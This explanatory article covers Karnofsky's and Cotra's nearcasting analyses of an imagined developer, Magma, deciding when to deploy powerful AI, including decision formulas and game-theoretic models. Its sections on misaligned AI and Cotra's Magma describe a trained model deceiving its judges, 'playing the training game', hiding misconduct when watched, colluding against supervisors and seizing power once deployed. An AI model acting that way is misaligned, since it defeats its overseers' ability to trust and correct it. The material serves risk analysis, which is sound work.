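# Nearcasting analyses of a leading AI developer facing the deployment problem

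## What is the deployment problem, and who analysed it this way?

The AI deployment problem is the question of how and when to build and use powerful AI when one is unsure how safe it is and how close others are to building their own. The name comes from Holden Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy in 2022, and his colleague Luke Muehlhauser. In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, Karnofsky (2022) listed the problem among questions for researchers to take up, and warned that most of them were vague and extremely hard to investigate. He worked on it himself over the next sixteen months, mostly through an imagined case in which an AI company called Magma believes it can build world-changing AI within about a year. Magma is ahead of its rivals but cannot be sure that its AI will be safe.

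### Transformative AI

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky defines transformative AI as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". A system qualifies if it changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution or the rise of agriculture did, regardless of its design or whether it resembles a human mind.

Karnofsky's standard example is PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), which is AI that can do essentially everything humans now do to advance science and technology. PASTA could be one system or several, with some writing papers, others designing manufacturing processes and others checking the work. He chose the example partly to avoid the debate over "artificial general intelligence", since he thinks something narrower would be enough to transform the world.

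Karnofsky thinks so because of a feedback loop. The number of human minds limits the pace of research and grows slowly, but a PASTA system could copy itself and run the copies at different speeds. Some of the copies' ideas would be for better and cheaper PASTA systems, which would produce more ideas in turn. If the loop works, a company that starts it some months before anyone else might get far ahead, and its decisions could then affect everybody. Karnofsky thought PASTA more likely than not to arrive this century. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), a post on his blog Cold Takes, he put the chance of it arriving within about fifteen years at more than 10%.

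### Misaligned AI, and the trouble with testing for it

Programmers wrote the chess program Deep Blue rule by rule, down to the number of points for a captured queen. AlphaZero, a later system, learned chess by playing against itself. After each game, the training process slightly strengthened or weakened connections in an artificial neural network, until the network reliably picked good moves. The trained network is a vast set of numbers. AlphaZero's designers know that it wins, but they cannot look inside and find an idea such as "try not to lose my queen".

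Karnofsky uses the contrast to explain how an AI could acquire aims that nobody chose. Training rewards results, and several different aims can lead to the same results. Suppose a research system is rewarded whenever its work brings more electric power under its control, simply because new technology and money often have that effect. It might begin to pursue electric power for its own sake, and its developers might not notice until it had become very capable. An AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend is *misaligned*. The fear in these writings is of misaligned systems strong enough to take control from humans.

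Karnofsky doubts that developers can solve much by testing a system, penalising any bad behaviour they find, and testing again. A system penalised for stealing money may learn not to steal, or it may learn not to steal when somebody is likely to find out, and the test results would look the same in both cases.

In the Cold Takes post, Karnofsky explains the difficulty with four comparisons. Lance Armstrong looked unusually clean because he hid his doping unusually well, and a capable AI might hide its conduct in the same way. King Lear had to judge his daughters before he gave them power, and humans can likewise only observe how an AI behaves while humans are still in charge. Experiments on mice teach medical researchers a limited amount about people, and Karnofsky thought the AI of early 2023 was too weak to show the kinds of deception most worth studying. Finally, he compares AI far beyond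 human ability to first contact with extraterrestrials. Nobody has experience with such AI, so a method that works on human-level systems may stop working on more capable ones.

The same post contains a fictional argument between two people at an AI company. One points to a chart showing safety incidents falling towards zero as the models grow. The other replies that the chart would look the same if the models were getting better at avoiding detection.

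That reply has force. If honest and deceptive systems pass the same tests, a pass is only weak evidence of safety. But it isn't evidence of danger either, so developers need another way to tell the systems apart. Karnofsky's main hope for this was "digital neuroscience", his term for research on reading a network's internal workings. At the time, researchers could fully decode only very small, deliberately simplified systems.

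### Cotra's Magma

In July 2022, Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Karnofsky's, analysed a concrete case of the danger in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. She imagined a company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex, to do the work of human scientists and engineers.

Alex takes in an image of a computer screen and puts out keystrokes. Magma first trains it to predict what comes next in text, video and other data, then to imitate a person using a computer. Magma then uses reinforcement learning on many tasks, from mathematics puzzles and games to software and business advice, scoring each attempt and adjusting the network towards whatever did well. Human judges supply many of the scores, though for some tasks they defer to an automatic measure such as the result of a game. Cotra calls the method "human feedback on diverse tasks" and chose it because it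 combines techniques that AI companies already used, applied at greater scale to harder and more varied work.

Magma takes ordinary precautions. Its staff reward honest and helpful conduct, look for lapses, add training examples that target them, and then test Alex on cases held back from training. Cotra expects this to remove every kind of bad behaviour that people can understand and test for. She calls the result "behavioral safety" and thinks it would be enough to make the product commercially viable.

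Cotra argues that this would still end badly. A system able to advance frontier science needs a broad understanding of the world, so Alex will know that it is a model in training, that people score it, and what those people notice and miss. Human judges make systematic mistakes, so on some tasks a misleading answer scores higher than an honest one. Training therefore pushes Alex to appear safe at all times and to deceive people when that raises its score. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

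The harm stays small while Alex is in the laboratory. Once Magma deploys many copies of Alex, they change the world faster than humans can follow, and human control weakens. Seizing power then serves Alex better than pleasing its judges, whether it seeks reward itself or some other aim it has acquired. If humans stopped and penalised an attempt to seize power, the penalty would tend to make Alex more patient, and later warning signs would be harder to see.

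Cotra concludes that a takeover by misaligned AI is more likely than not under three assumptions: (1) AI companies race to train the most powerful models they can, (2) human feedback on diverse tasks is enough, at sufficient scale, to produce AI that advances science by itself, and (3) companies take only basic and obvious precautions against takeover. She finds the second assumption plausible. She adopts the other two to see what would happen without special effort, and does not assert that either is true. She also considers the exact scenario very unlikely, and expects slower progress with no clear break between laboratory development and use. Her conclusion rests on reasoning about a training process that nobody had yet run at the scale she describes.

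The danger depends largely on how Alex generalises from its scores. A network trained on a large amount of human writing might end up trying to do what its supervisor hopes for, in the ordinary sense of those words, rather than seeking the highest score by any means. Karnofsky wrote in March 2023 that a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to produce that outcome. He thought danger was likely by default but not certain.

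### What it means to deploy, and why alignment is a separate problem

Deployment here means more than releasing a product. In Cotra's story, it begins when Alex can act directly on the world outside the laboratory, for instance through the internet. Training continues after that point, and Alex doesn't need to serve customers, since its main job is research and development. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, suggests that free access to the internet could by itself be enough for a misaligned system to exploit security holes, copy itself in large numbers and find people to manipulate. A developer that keeps its best model for its own researchers may therefore have already deployed it in the sense that matters for catastrophe.

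The deployment problem is the strategic and political question of what an AI developer should do, given what it knows about its own system and everyone else's. It differs from the alignment problem, which is the technical problem of designing a powerful AI system that behaves as intended. If Magma does not trust its system, using it might cause a disaster, which Karnofsky calls "action risk", while holding back leaves powerful AI in the hands of companies that may be less careful, which he calls "inaction risk". If Magma does trust its system, other companies can still build dangerous ones, and Magma has to decide how to respond. Better alignment techniques would help in both cases, but Magma would still have to choose what to do.

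The two problems are connected in practice, because how much evidence of safety Magma should demand depends partly on how soon others will act and how careful they are. Karnofsky also dislikes talk of "solving" alignment as if it were a single event. He pictures a developer making catastrophe as unlikely as it can for particular systems in particular uses, then using those systems to help make the next, more capable ones safe. Magma would therefore face the decision to deploy repeatedly.

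### The writings of 2022 and 2023

Karnofsky started from Cotra's conclusion that if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI, disaster is likely unless somebody takes specific measures to prevent it. He makes the same case for general readers in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* on Cold Takes. The writings on Magma are about what those measures might be and who would have to take them.

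The analyses begin in August 2022 with *AI Strategy Nearcasting*, in which Karnofsky asks how anyone can choose useful actions when so little is known about the arrival of transformative AI. He wanted more clarity in order to make grants, since an action that helps under one theory of how AI will develop can do harm under another. He proposed "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions as if transformative AI arrived in a world much like the present one.

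On 29 August 2022 he published *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, which covers what Magma could do to make its own systems safe and how well that might work. He judged the risk of misaligned AI "serious but not inevitable". In his analysis of the deployment problem, published that September, he added an imagined international agency, IAIA, which monitors AI projects and presses dangerous ones to stop. He asked what Magma and the agency should each try to do before and after Magma has a powerful system that it trusts.

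In late 2022, forecaster Eli Lifland and researcher Charlotte Siegmann published a response to the August piece on alignment. They ask which properties Magma should most want in its AI systems and how it could keep those systems from colluding against their supervisors. They also estimate Magma's chance of avoiding catastrophe.

Karnofsky then wrote for a wider audience. *Racing through a minefield* (2022), published on 22 December, summarises his deployment analysis of how careful developers could stay ahead of careless ones without causing the disaster themselves. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), published on 13 January, describes what failure might look like if companies fixed each visible problem and otherwise carried on. In *Success without dignity*, published in March 2023, he asked whether humanity might avoid an AI takeover through luck and fairly ordinary precautions,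 even if the field of AI safety hardly grew. In the last of these, *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (2023), published on 6 June, he asked which kinds of work would improve the odds even if people neglected the others, and picked out alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI companies, and information security.

Karnofsky based the August piece heavily on conversations with Cotra and two other researchers, Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, and he commented on Lifland and Siegmann's response before they published it. Agreement among these writings is therefore not independent confirmation.

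Karnofsky's own position also matters to how one reads them. He co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which was one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk, and he had also sat on OpenAI's board. In the playbook he disclosed that his wife was co-founder and president of Anthropic, an AI developer, and held significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He later left Open Philanthropy and was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Fortune (2025) reported that he joined Anthropic in January 2025. According to *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile page from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, his work at Anthropic centres on the design of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments. In a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argued that a company at the frontier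 can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures for others to adopt, trying out policies that regulators could later require, and gathering data on what advanced AI can do.

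## What is nearcasting, and what does the scenario assume?

Nearcasting means answering strategic questions about transformative AI by assuming it arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. Karnofsky's work as a grantmaker shows why this might help. Suppose a funder could help a careful AI company move faster. The grant looks good if what matters most is who builds transformative AI, but it could make things worse if the main danger is that companies race each other. This is hard to settle for a world thirty years away, when the companies and their methods are unknown. Karnofsky therefore assumes circumstances roughly like today's, works out an answer, and then asks how reality might differ.

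The Magma scenario assumes that transformative AI will come soon, from methods that AI companies already use. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky compared nearcasting to asking where a ship is pointed now before asking where it will end up.

### The analogy with election now-casts

The word "nearcasting" comes from "nowcasting". During the 2016 US presidential campaign, Nate Silver's site FiveThirtyEight published a "Now-Cast", an estimate of who would win if the election were held that day, as well as forecasts of the November result. In late July, according to Gawker's *Don't Listen to Nate Silver, Listen to Me*, the Now-Cast gave Donald Trump a 53.8% chance of winning, while one of the forecasts gave Hillary Clinton a 59.5% chance.

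Both figures could be reasonable. One party had just held its convention and the other had not, and candidates often get a temporary lift in the polls after a convention. A forecaster can allow for the lift to fade by November, but it still counts in an imaginary election held the same day. Salon nevertheless ran a headline saying that Silver's "election forecast" had Trump winning. The statistician Thomas Lumley (2016), in *Going for the headlines*, pointed out that the number came from the Now-Cast, not from either of Silver's actual forecasts. Trump's win in November doesn't show whether the Now-Cast was right in July, because there was no election in July to check it against.

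Karnofsky thought that imagining transformative AI arriving today would be "a bit much", so he set his scenario slightly in the future. His nearcasts can be mistaken for forecasts, as Silver's Now-Cast could, and the risk is probably greater because they are stories and arguments with no forecast printed alongside.

### What Karnofsky hoped to gain

He claimed three benefits for nearcasting and called all of them speculative. The most modest is that a nearcast gives people somewhere to start. Once they have an answer for a world like the present one, they can ask which expected changes would alter it. In *Framing AI strategy*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2023) describes doing this by picturing a near future in which someone could build powerful AI, then asking what goals people should have there, which actions would matter and which facts make those actions possible. An action might require a company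 to have a particular AI capability, for example, or require every major company to believe in the risk. He then asks how the real world will probably differ and how that would change his answers. Stein-Perlman sees much of the value in this last step, because it makes him notice what he expects to change and why it matters.

Karnofsky also argued that nearcasting focuses on the cases where thinking ahead is most useful. If transformative AI comes very soon, the world will probably still look much like today's, so the assumptions are most likely to hold. People will also have the least time to react, and fewer will have prepared. Stein-Perlman gives similar reasons for putting extra weight on early arrival. We understand the near future better, and if AI takes longer, there will be more time to revise the plans and more people to do it. He adds that work on any one scenario has diminishing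 returns, so researchers as a group should study a range of possible worlds.

The remaining benefit is a feedback loop. People who repeat the exercise every few years can see how their conclusions change as the world changes. Karnofsky suspected that they would learn more this way than by constantly refining a plan for AI thirty years off. He did not consider this a "great" or even "good" feedback loop, but he thought others were hard to find in this field.

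Repeating a nearcast gives weak feedback, because an analyst who reaches a new conclusion may be responding to a changed world or may have changed their mind, and neither shows that the old conclusion was wrong for the old circumstances. A weather forecaster who predicts rain, by contrast, learns of an error when the day stays dry. Better feedback has since come from elsewhere. Introducing a later interview with Karnofsky, Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours wrote that AI safety work had for years been mostly theorising with little feedback, and that according to Karnofsky this had completely reversed.

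### Can people reason about imagined futures?

Karnofsky's main reservation about nearcasting was that people are arguably quite bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures. Most of the best human knowledge has relied on observation and experiment, and a nearcaster has little of either. He expected nearcasts to be far less trustworthy than good natural science, and any particular one to look "pretty silly" in some respects in hindsight.

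He still thought too few people were doing this kind of work, because the stakes are so high that even a little extra clarity would be valuable. He also doubted that the evidence against futurism was strong. In *The track record of futurists seems ... fine* (2022), he discussed an exercise that scored the nonfiction predictions of mid-20th-century science fiction writers, and judged the results neither great nor terrible. Earlier futurists had also worked without what now seem to be good forecasting habits, such as giving each prediction a probability. He put little weight on the track record of any style of thinking, since such records tend to be inconclusive and people have done good work while breaking almost every rule about how to inquire.

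These replies are in some tension. If track records are inconclusive, a passable one for science fiction writers gives nearcasting little support. That record is also disputed, and at least one detailed review of past predictions rated futurists much lower and counted this against present-day attempts at long-range prediction. The high stakes are still a reason to try nearcasting, but they don't make its results more believable.

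Karnofsky thinks a nearcaster needs to judge which features of a scenario are robust and which are too specific to bet on. For comparison, it is reasonable to predict that average global temperatures will rise over several decades, even though nobody can say whether it will rain on a given day a few weeks from now. He says he is generally more comfortable predicting what technology will be able to do at a given price than predicting which products people will adopt or how regulation will affect them.

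The deployment problem is a hard case by that standard, because much of it concerns how rival companies and governments will behave. That is closer to the kind of question Karnofsky trusts himself less to answer.

One commenter on his proposal objected to the name. The commenter argued that election analysts and meteorologists have a record of successful forecasts and decent feedback, and that a nowcast extends their methods only a little. Nearcasting has no such record or feedback, so to the commenter the name "feels pretty fake", especially if later posts use it without explanation. The commenter half-seriously suggested SPARTA instead, for "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis".

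The commenter is right about the name, because FiveThirtyEight's record with polls is no evidence that anyone can reason well about Magma. But Karnofsky said only that nowcasting had inspired the term, and he claims no such record in his list of reservations.

"Scenario planning" would also have been a more informative label. It is an established way for organisations to prepare for uncertain futures. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues call it critical for strategists at times of radical uncertainty in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (2026). But scenario planners usually compare several contrasting futures, while Karnofsky works through one in detail and leaves the comparison for later.

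### The assumptions about Magma

The scenario centres on a single company, Magma. Karnofsky says he did this "purely for convenience", and that he would say largely the same things about other companies if he discussed them. The simplification lets him ask what a specific company should do, given its budget, its staff and a system it can release or hold back. But it also hides a difference between companies, because Magma is the leader and a company in third place might have no time to spare. Advice about how long to wait could therefore not apply to both, though advice about testing a system carefully could.

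The scenario assumes that transformative AI is "knowably near, but not yet here". Magma's leaders have good reason to believe that they could develop something like PASTA within about a year, and they have not already done so without realizing. If they did not know it was near, they would have little basis for accepting the downsides of delay or for warning governments and rivals. If they had already built it without realizing, a dangerous system might be at work before they had made any decision.

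The scenario was never an estimate of when transformative AI would arrive. When Cotra invented Magma in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, she wrote that the world could plausibly develop transformative AI in the coming 15 to 30 years.

The scenario assumes that Magma trains its AI with human feedback on diverse tasks, the method in Cotra's analysis. The danger in the scenario comes from this assumption. Much earlier writing about alignment dealt with abstract difficulties, such as how to state human values precisely. Assuming a specific training method lets analysts go through the stages of training and ask what each would reward.

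Karnofsky then takes as a premise Cotra's conclusion that the default path leads to an attempted takeover. He states it in the present tense "for convenience" and says he does not mean to imply confidence. Readers who reject Cotra's argument will find Magma's dilemma much less serious because they have less reason to fear Magma's own system, though they can still worry that a careless rival will do harm.

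Karnofsky also supposes that Magma can delay deploying a given system by 6 to 24 months for the sake of safety, without worrying that a competitor will deploy something similar and less safe in the meantime. He suggests this could be because Magma is well ahead in money, algorithms or talent, or because its nearest competitors are about as cautious as it is.

With no slack, holding back would mean that someone else deployed first, and extra safety work would achieve little. With unlimited slack, Magma could wait until it was sure. Between these extremes, it has to decide how much of its limited time to spend on safety work before deploying.

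Some safety measures cannot be rushed, even by a company with plenty of staff. Karnofsky gives the example of computer security, where finding and patching particular holes may be quick but developing a secure operating system could take much longer. Part of such work may have to wait until highly capable AI exists, so an extra year then could be worth more than one earlier.

The range is the time between Magma's first transformative system and a comparable one from someone else. The scenario could last longer than two years if Magma keeps improving its systems and stays ahead.

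In their response to Karnofsky, Lifland and Siegmann ask whether a gap of this size is likely. Companies might manage to cooperate, in which case they could wait more than two years, or they might compete and steal each other's secrets, in which case the leader might have less than six months. Lifland and Siegmann leave this as a question for research. The two reasons for the delay could also fail in different ways, since theft can suddenly erase a technical lead, while a delay that depends on others being cautious ends if they stop.

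Otherwise the world has changed little. AI developers may have new network designs, but they still train models by trial and error and know little about what happens inside them. AI has many new commercial uses and may have substantially affected the economy. But it cannot yet fully automate science and technology, and it cannot give anyone a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

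The scenario also assumes that economic growth has not become "explosive", which Karnofsky defines as more than 30% a year, very roughly ten times the current global rate. An economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth and in under three years at 30%.

Because the scenario assumes little change, Karnofsky can reason about familiar companies, governments and training methods. The assumption also rules out some easy solutions for Magma, such as inspecting its model to learn the model's aims or starting with a trusted AI scientist that can solve the problem for it.

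### IAIA and the assumption of good actors

For the deployment analysis, Karnofsky added the International AI Agency (IAIA), whose name echoes that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. IAIA monitors AI projects and presses dangerous ones to stop. It also does work better suited to a neutral body than to a company, such as helping competitors reach agreements.

He left IAIA's legal form open. It might be a private nonprofit that monitors companies with their permission, or an agency backed by a treaty. For most of the analysis, its power is mainly informal. It has attracted leading experts, and governments follow its recommendations by default because the recommendations are well argued. Formal powers could speed this up. The US Congress, for instance, might authorise the executive branch in advance to act on IAIA's advice. Even without such powers, a company could benefit from IAIA's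 endorsement if large suppliers of computing power favoured the projects IAIA approved.

Including IAIA lets Karnofsky discuss monitoring Magma's competitors and enforcing limits on them without first settling which country or institution would do so. A company has no authority to inspect its rivals, and they have good reason to distrust a competitor that asks them to stop.

An IAIA that has a clear view of every major AI project, and whose advice governments follow by default, also fits poorly with the assumption that little else has changed since 2022. Karnofsky acknowledged that IAIA was more speculative than Magma and unlike any existing actor. Conclusions that rely on an effective IAIA are therefore less of a nearcast than conclusions about what Magma can do alone.

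He also assumed that Magma and IAIA are both "good actors", meaning that each does what it can to bring about a good long-run outcome for humanity, "in actuality, not just in intention", and each sees the other this way. A sincere company that persuades itself that its profitable product must be safe would not qualify, and neither would a well-meaning agency that made foolish decisions.

Karnofsky called this set-up "relatively rosy" and chose it to bring out as many potential strategies as he could. With less trust, Magma might be wary of approaching IAIA and take only actions that need no cooperation, and IAIA might treat Magma as an adversary. The scenario does not assume the same of everyone else, since the problem depends on other developers being less careful.

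The analysis therefore describes what good and competent organisations could attempt. It offers little help in deciding how far to trust a real company that says it is behaving like Magma. An outsider would need to know whether commercial interests had distorted the company's view of the risk, and the scenario assumes they have not.

Karnofsky also set aside the question of who should govern the world. He aimed for an outcome where advanced technology is safe and widely available, and existing governments are mostly still in charge of the same populations. He thought many parties could accept that outcome even if few considered it ideal. He wanted to leave improving those arrangements to the world as a whole rather than to Magma or its AI.

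### Why the scenario implies a very fast takeoff

The scenario assumes that Magma is about a year from AI that can automate scientific and technological research, yet that the world still looks much as it did in 2022. Together, these assumptions imply a very fast "takeoff", the usual term for the transition from roughly present-day AI to AI that has radically changed the world.

Karnofsky pointed this out himself and called it a key way reality would probably differ from the scenario. He expected the transition to be much faster than most people imagined, but not quite that fast. In the catastrophe story he published on Cold Takes in January 2023, the transition is more gradual. Companies first use AI for limited jobs such as customer service. Later, a single AI is often about as helpful to a research team as a top human scientist, and AI systems write papers on AI almost by themselves and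 help design better computer chips. The world has already changed considerably by the time the danger becomes acute.

Karnofsky kept the faster version partly because it is easier to think about. In the Magma scenario, a company has one very powerful system and must decide whether to deploy it. In a gradual transition, a company might be deciding for the twentieth time that year whether to release a system slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous than what is already available. Karnofsky thought it best to study a few large decisions first and then generalise to many small ones. He also thought a fast takeoff was more likely if transformative AI came soon, so the simplification fits the cases in which early preparation would help most.

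The generalisation may not hold for a company that makes twenty small decisions. Such a company may never reach a point where stopping seems clearly justified, because each release adds only a little risk. A rival can also catch up between releases. But the company gets more chances to learn from mistakes while the consequences are still limited.

Takeoff speed also affects how hard it is to make AI safe. Karnofsky thought the outlook very bad if AI systems became far more capable than the people and systems supervising them. Such an AI might recommend security changes that looked sensible but created new vulnerabilities, or work out whether it was being tested. He noticed that many people who were confident of failure imagined a sudden jump to such systems, while many who expected success imagined small steps, with people using each trusted system to supervise a slightly stronger one.

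Even in a fast transition, a developer may not have to jump straight to a vastly more capable system. Karnofsky reports the argument that even if somebody discovered overnight how to build vastly superhuman AI, they could run the same method with much less computing power and get a system only slightly stronger than the ones they already trusted. He found this plausible and knew of no good answer to it. But the developer would have to choose the weaker system and have enough time to work up from it. The argument therefore depends on the 6 to 24 months of slack, and on Magma being willing to use them.

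### Conclusions given the assumptions, and forecasts

Karnofsky warned that he would write "the alignment problem is difficult" when he meant that it is difficult in the future he most easily pictures. This shorthand makes his scenarios easier to read but also easy to quote as predictions.

Karnofsky argues, for example, that Magma would improve its odds by continuing careful training and testing well past the point needed for a useful product. That conclusion is conditional on the scenario's assumptions, so it could still be correct if transformative AI arrived in 2070 from a different method, although it might then be useless. His estimate that PASTA had more than a 10% chance of arriving within about fifteen years is a forecast, so what happens over that period is direct evidence for or against it.

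Probabilities can also be conditional. Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover "in this nearcast" below 10% or above 90%. To turn a figure of that kind into a forecast, one needs two more numbers. Let N stand for the nearcast's assumptions being true:

P(takeover) = P(takeover | N) × P(N) + P(takeover | not N) × (1 − P(N))

Suppose, for illustration, that the assumptions have a 10% chance of holding and that a takeover is 50% likely if they do. That contributes five percentage points to the overall probability of takeover. The nearcast doesn't give a probability of takeover for the other 90% of cases, so the overall probability could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

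The recommendations rest on different assumptions, so one wrong assumption wouldn't undermine all of them. Protecting a powerful model from thieves makes sense whether transformative AI is one year away or ten, and whether or not IAIA exists. Holding a finished system back for a year makes much less sense if a careless rival is three months behind.

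## How should the developer weigh deploying against holding back?

Magma has to weigh action risk, the chance that its own system causes a catastrophe, against inaction risk, the chance that somebody else's system causes one while it holds back. It could in principle choose the smaller risk, but it has to estimate both itself from poor evidence, and it has a strong interest in the answer.

### How each risk arises

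In Karnofsky's account of action risk, Magma uses its AI systems to make money or cure cancer, without realising that they are misaligned and will take control once they find a way. The people at Magma may have been quite careful by the standards of a normal software company.

Magma faces inaction risk if its leaders decide, out of caution, not to build AI advanced enough to cause a catastrophe, because another developer could still build it. Karnofsky thinks the danger from another developer would be similar and arguably greater, since a company that deploys when Magma won't may be less careful in general. Magma also runs this risk while it waits, even if it plans to deploy eventually.

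Karnofsky's goal for Magma is to make less cautious actors less likely to cause a catastrophe and to avoid causing one itself. If Magma's leaders cared only about keeping it blameless, they would ignore inaction risk and never deploy.

Some actions reduce both risks. If Magma finds an easier way to make AI safe and shares it, everyone's systems become less dangerous. But the timing of deployment is mostly a trade-off, since six more months of testing also gives rivals six more months to catch up. Deployment can also reduce danger. A safe system could find and fix security holes before someone else's misaligned system exploits them, so Magma can't assume that waiting is the cautious choice.

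### The rule, and the estimates it needs

In a footnote to his post on racing through a minefield, Karnofsky writes that a developer should, in theory, deploy if the risks of not deploying are greater than the risks of deploying. He adds that this depends on information that is hard to assess: how safe the developer's own system is, how dangerous other people's systems are, and how soon those systems will arrive.

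The developer, Magma, would find it hard to judge how safe its own system is, because a deceptive system might pass the same tests as an honest one. Its estimate would therefore rest partly on general views about how hard alignment is, and experts disagree enormously about that. Karnofsky's 2021 Cold Takes post *How to make the best of the most important century?* cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Respondents' estimates of the chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%. Magma would know much more about its own system than the respondents could know about AI in general, but its staff might still disagree.

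Karnofsky later met a version of this problem at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he describes a "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it no longer had a convincing argument that one particular risk was low. More than nine months later, despite considerable work, including a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Misalignment could be even harder to study because models might be deceptive.

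Magma also has to estimate how close its rivals are to deploying and how dangerous their systems would be. Both are hard to judge from outside, because rivals may keep their best systems private for months and Magma probably can't inspect their safety work. Rough estimates are enough if the risk of deploying is obviously much larger or smaller than the risk of holding back, but when the two are close, a modest error can change the decision.

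### A worked example

The example below is purely an illustration. The numbers are invented, and neither they nor the formulas come from Karnofsky. Suppose Magma can deploy now or after a delay that it spends on safety work:

- a₀ = 20% is the chance that Magma's system causes a catastrophe if Magma deploys now.
- a₁ = 8% is the same chance if Magma deploys after the delay.
- q is the chance that a rival deploys during the delay.
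- b = 40% is the chance that the rival's system then causes a catastrophe.
- s = 5% is the remaining risk from rivals once Magma has a safe system in use.

If Magma deploys now, either its own system causes a catastrophe or it doesn't and the remaining risk from rivals applies:

a₀ + (1 − a₀)s = 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 24%

If Magma waits, a rival might cause a catastrophe first, with probability qb. Otherwise Magma deploys its improved system, and the remaining risk from rivals applies as before:

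qb + (1 − qb)(a₁ + (1 − a₁)s)

| Chance that a rival deploys during the delay (q) | Total risk if Magma deploys now | Total risk if Magma waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24% | 13% |
| 5% | 24% | 14% |
| 20% | 24% | 20% |
| 33% | 24% | 24% |
| 50% | 24% | 30% |

Waiting is better until q reaches about 33%. The break-even point has a simple formula:

q = (a₀ − a₁) / (b(1 − a₁))

The remaining risk from rivals, s, cancels out of the comparison because it is the same whether Magma deploys now or later. Magma can therefore choose its timing without estimating s, as long as the delay doesn't change s. Magma does need to know how much the delay would improve its own system, how likely a rival is to deploy in the meantime, and how dangerous that rival's system would be.

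### Waiting while the lead lasts

In the nearcast, Magma has 6 to 24 months in which a rival is unlikely to deploy anything comparable, so q is near zero during that time. If q is zero, waiting reduces the total risk whenever it makes Magma's own system any safer. Even cutting the risk from Magma's system from 20% to 19% would justify the delay if q were below about 3%.

Karnofsky's dilemma is therefore much less severe at the start of the lead than it first appears. Magma should wait, and the harder questions are how to use the time and what to do as it runs out. Safety work will probably have diminishing returns. If a second delay would reduce the risk from Magma's system only from 8% to 6%, the break-even point would be about 5%. Rivals would also be closer than they were during the first delay.

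Anthropic's 2026 policy has a similar condition. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company will adopt some stronger safety measures only if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead.

A developer with no lead is in a very different position. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. Let V be the value of winning, I the cost of deploying, D the cost of a catastrophe and π the chance that the system is aligned. If the winner takes everything, the players' expected payoffs are:

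- First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second: −(1 − π)D

Both players suffer the catastrophe, so its harm, D, cancels out when one payoff is subtracted from the other. Going first is therefore better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. Tan calls the cases where a player deploys despite a negative expected payoff the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as D rises.

Tan's result depends on each player choosing between deploying and letting an equally unsafe rival deploy at the same moment, so holding back doesn't prevent an unsafe deployment. In the worked example, this would set q to 100% and remove most of the benefit of delay. The result doesn't support racing when Magma has a year's lead, but it applies more closely as that lead shrinks.

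Magma's own conduct can also change q. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a developer's actions affect how likely its adversary is to race. If visible preparations to deploy would make a rival hurry, a calculation that treats q as fixed will underrate restraint. But restraint can also backfire. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would now see a unilateral pause as an opportunity.

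*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how both deploying and holding back can make sense. In its model, two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. In one possible pattern, called "pacing", the leader races to a chosen distance beyond safety research, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up, while the firm behind keeps racing.

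When the risk of disaster is low enough, only racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing course alone. When the risk is high enough, only pacing is. In between, both are equilibria, so each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that stops pacing can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Magma therefore has reason to want better information about its rivals, and perhaps to let them see more of its own progress.

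### Errors in Magma's own favour

Suppose Magma believes its system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if deployed now, but the true figure is 20% and all its other estimates are correct. Its break-even point falls from about 33% to about 5%.

If q is really 20%, Magma will calculate a total risk of 14.5% from deploying and about 20% from waiting, so it will deploy. But the true risk from deploying is 24%, so Magma will have raised the risk of a catastrophe while believing it was lowering it.

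Other errors have similar effects. If Magma halves its estimates of its own risk both before and after the delay, its break-even point is about 16%. The result is the same if it judges its own system correctly but thinks the rival's is twice as dangerous as it really is. Magma could also wait too long out of caution, but its commercial interests and its pride in its own work would mostly push it the other way.

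A real lead gives Magma some protection. If q is 1% and Magma knows it, Magma will wait even with the biased estimate of 10%. The protection fails if Magma convinces itself that more safety work would achieve nothing, or that a rival is much closer than the rival really is.

In the same footnote as the decision rule, Karnofsky warns that it will probably be easy for a developer to think, "My systems are safer than others'; I should go for it." In his deployment analysis, he also wants a high bar for knowingly deploying a risky system as a last resort, because any actor might be biased towards thinking the world is better off if it acts first.

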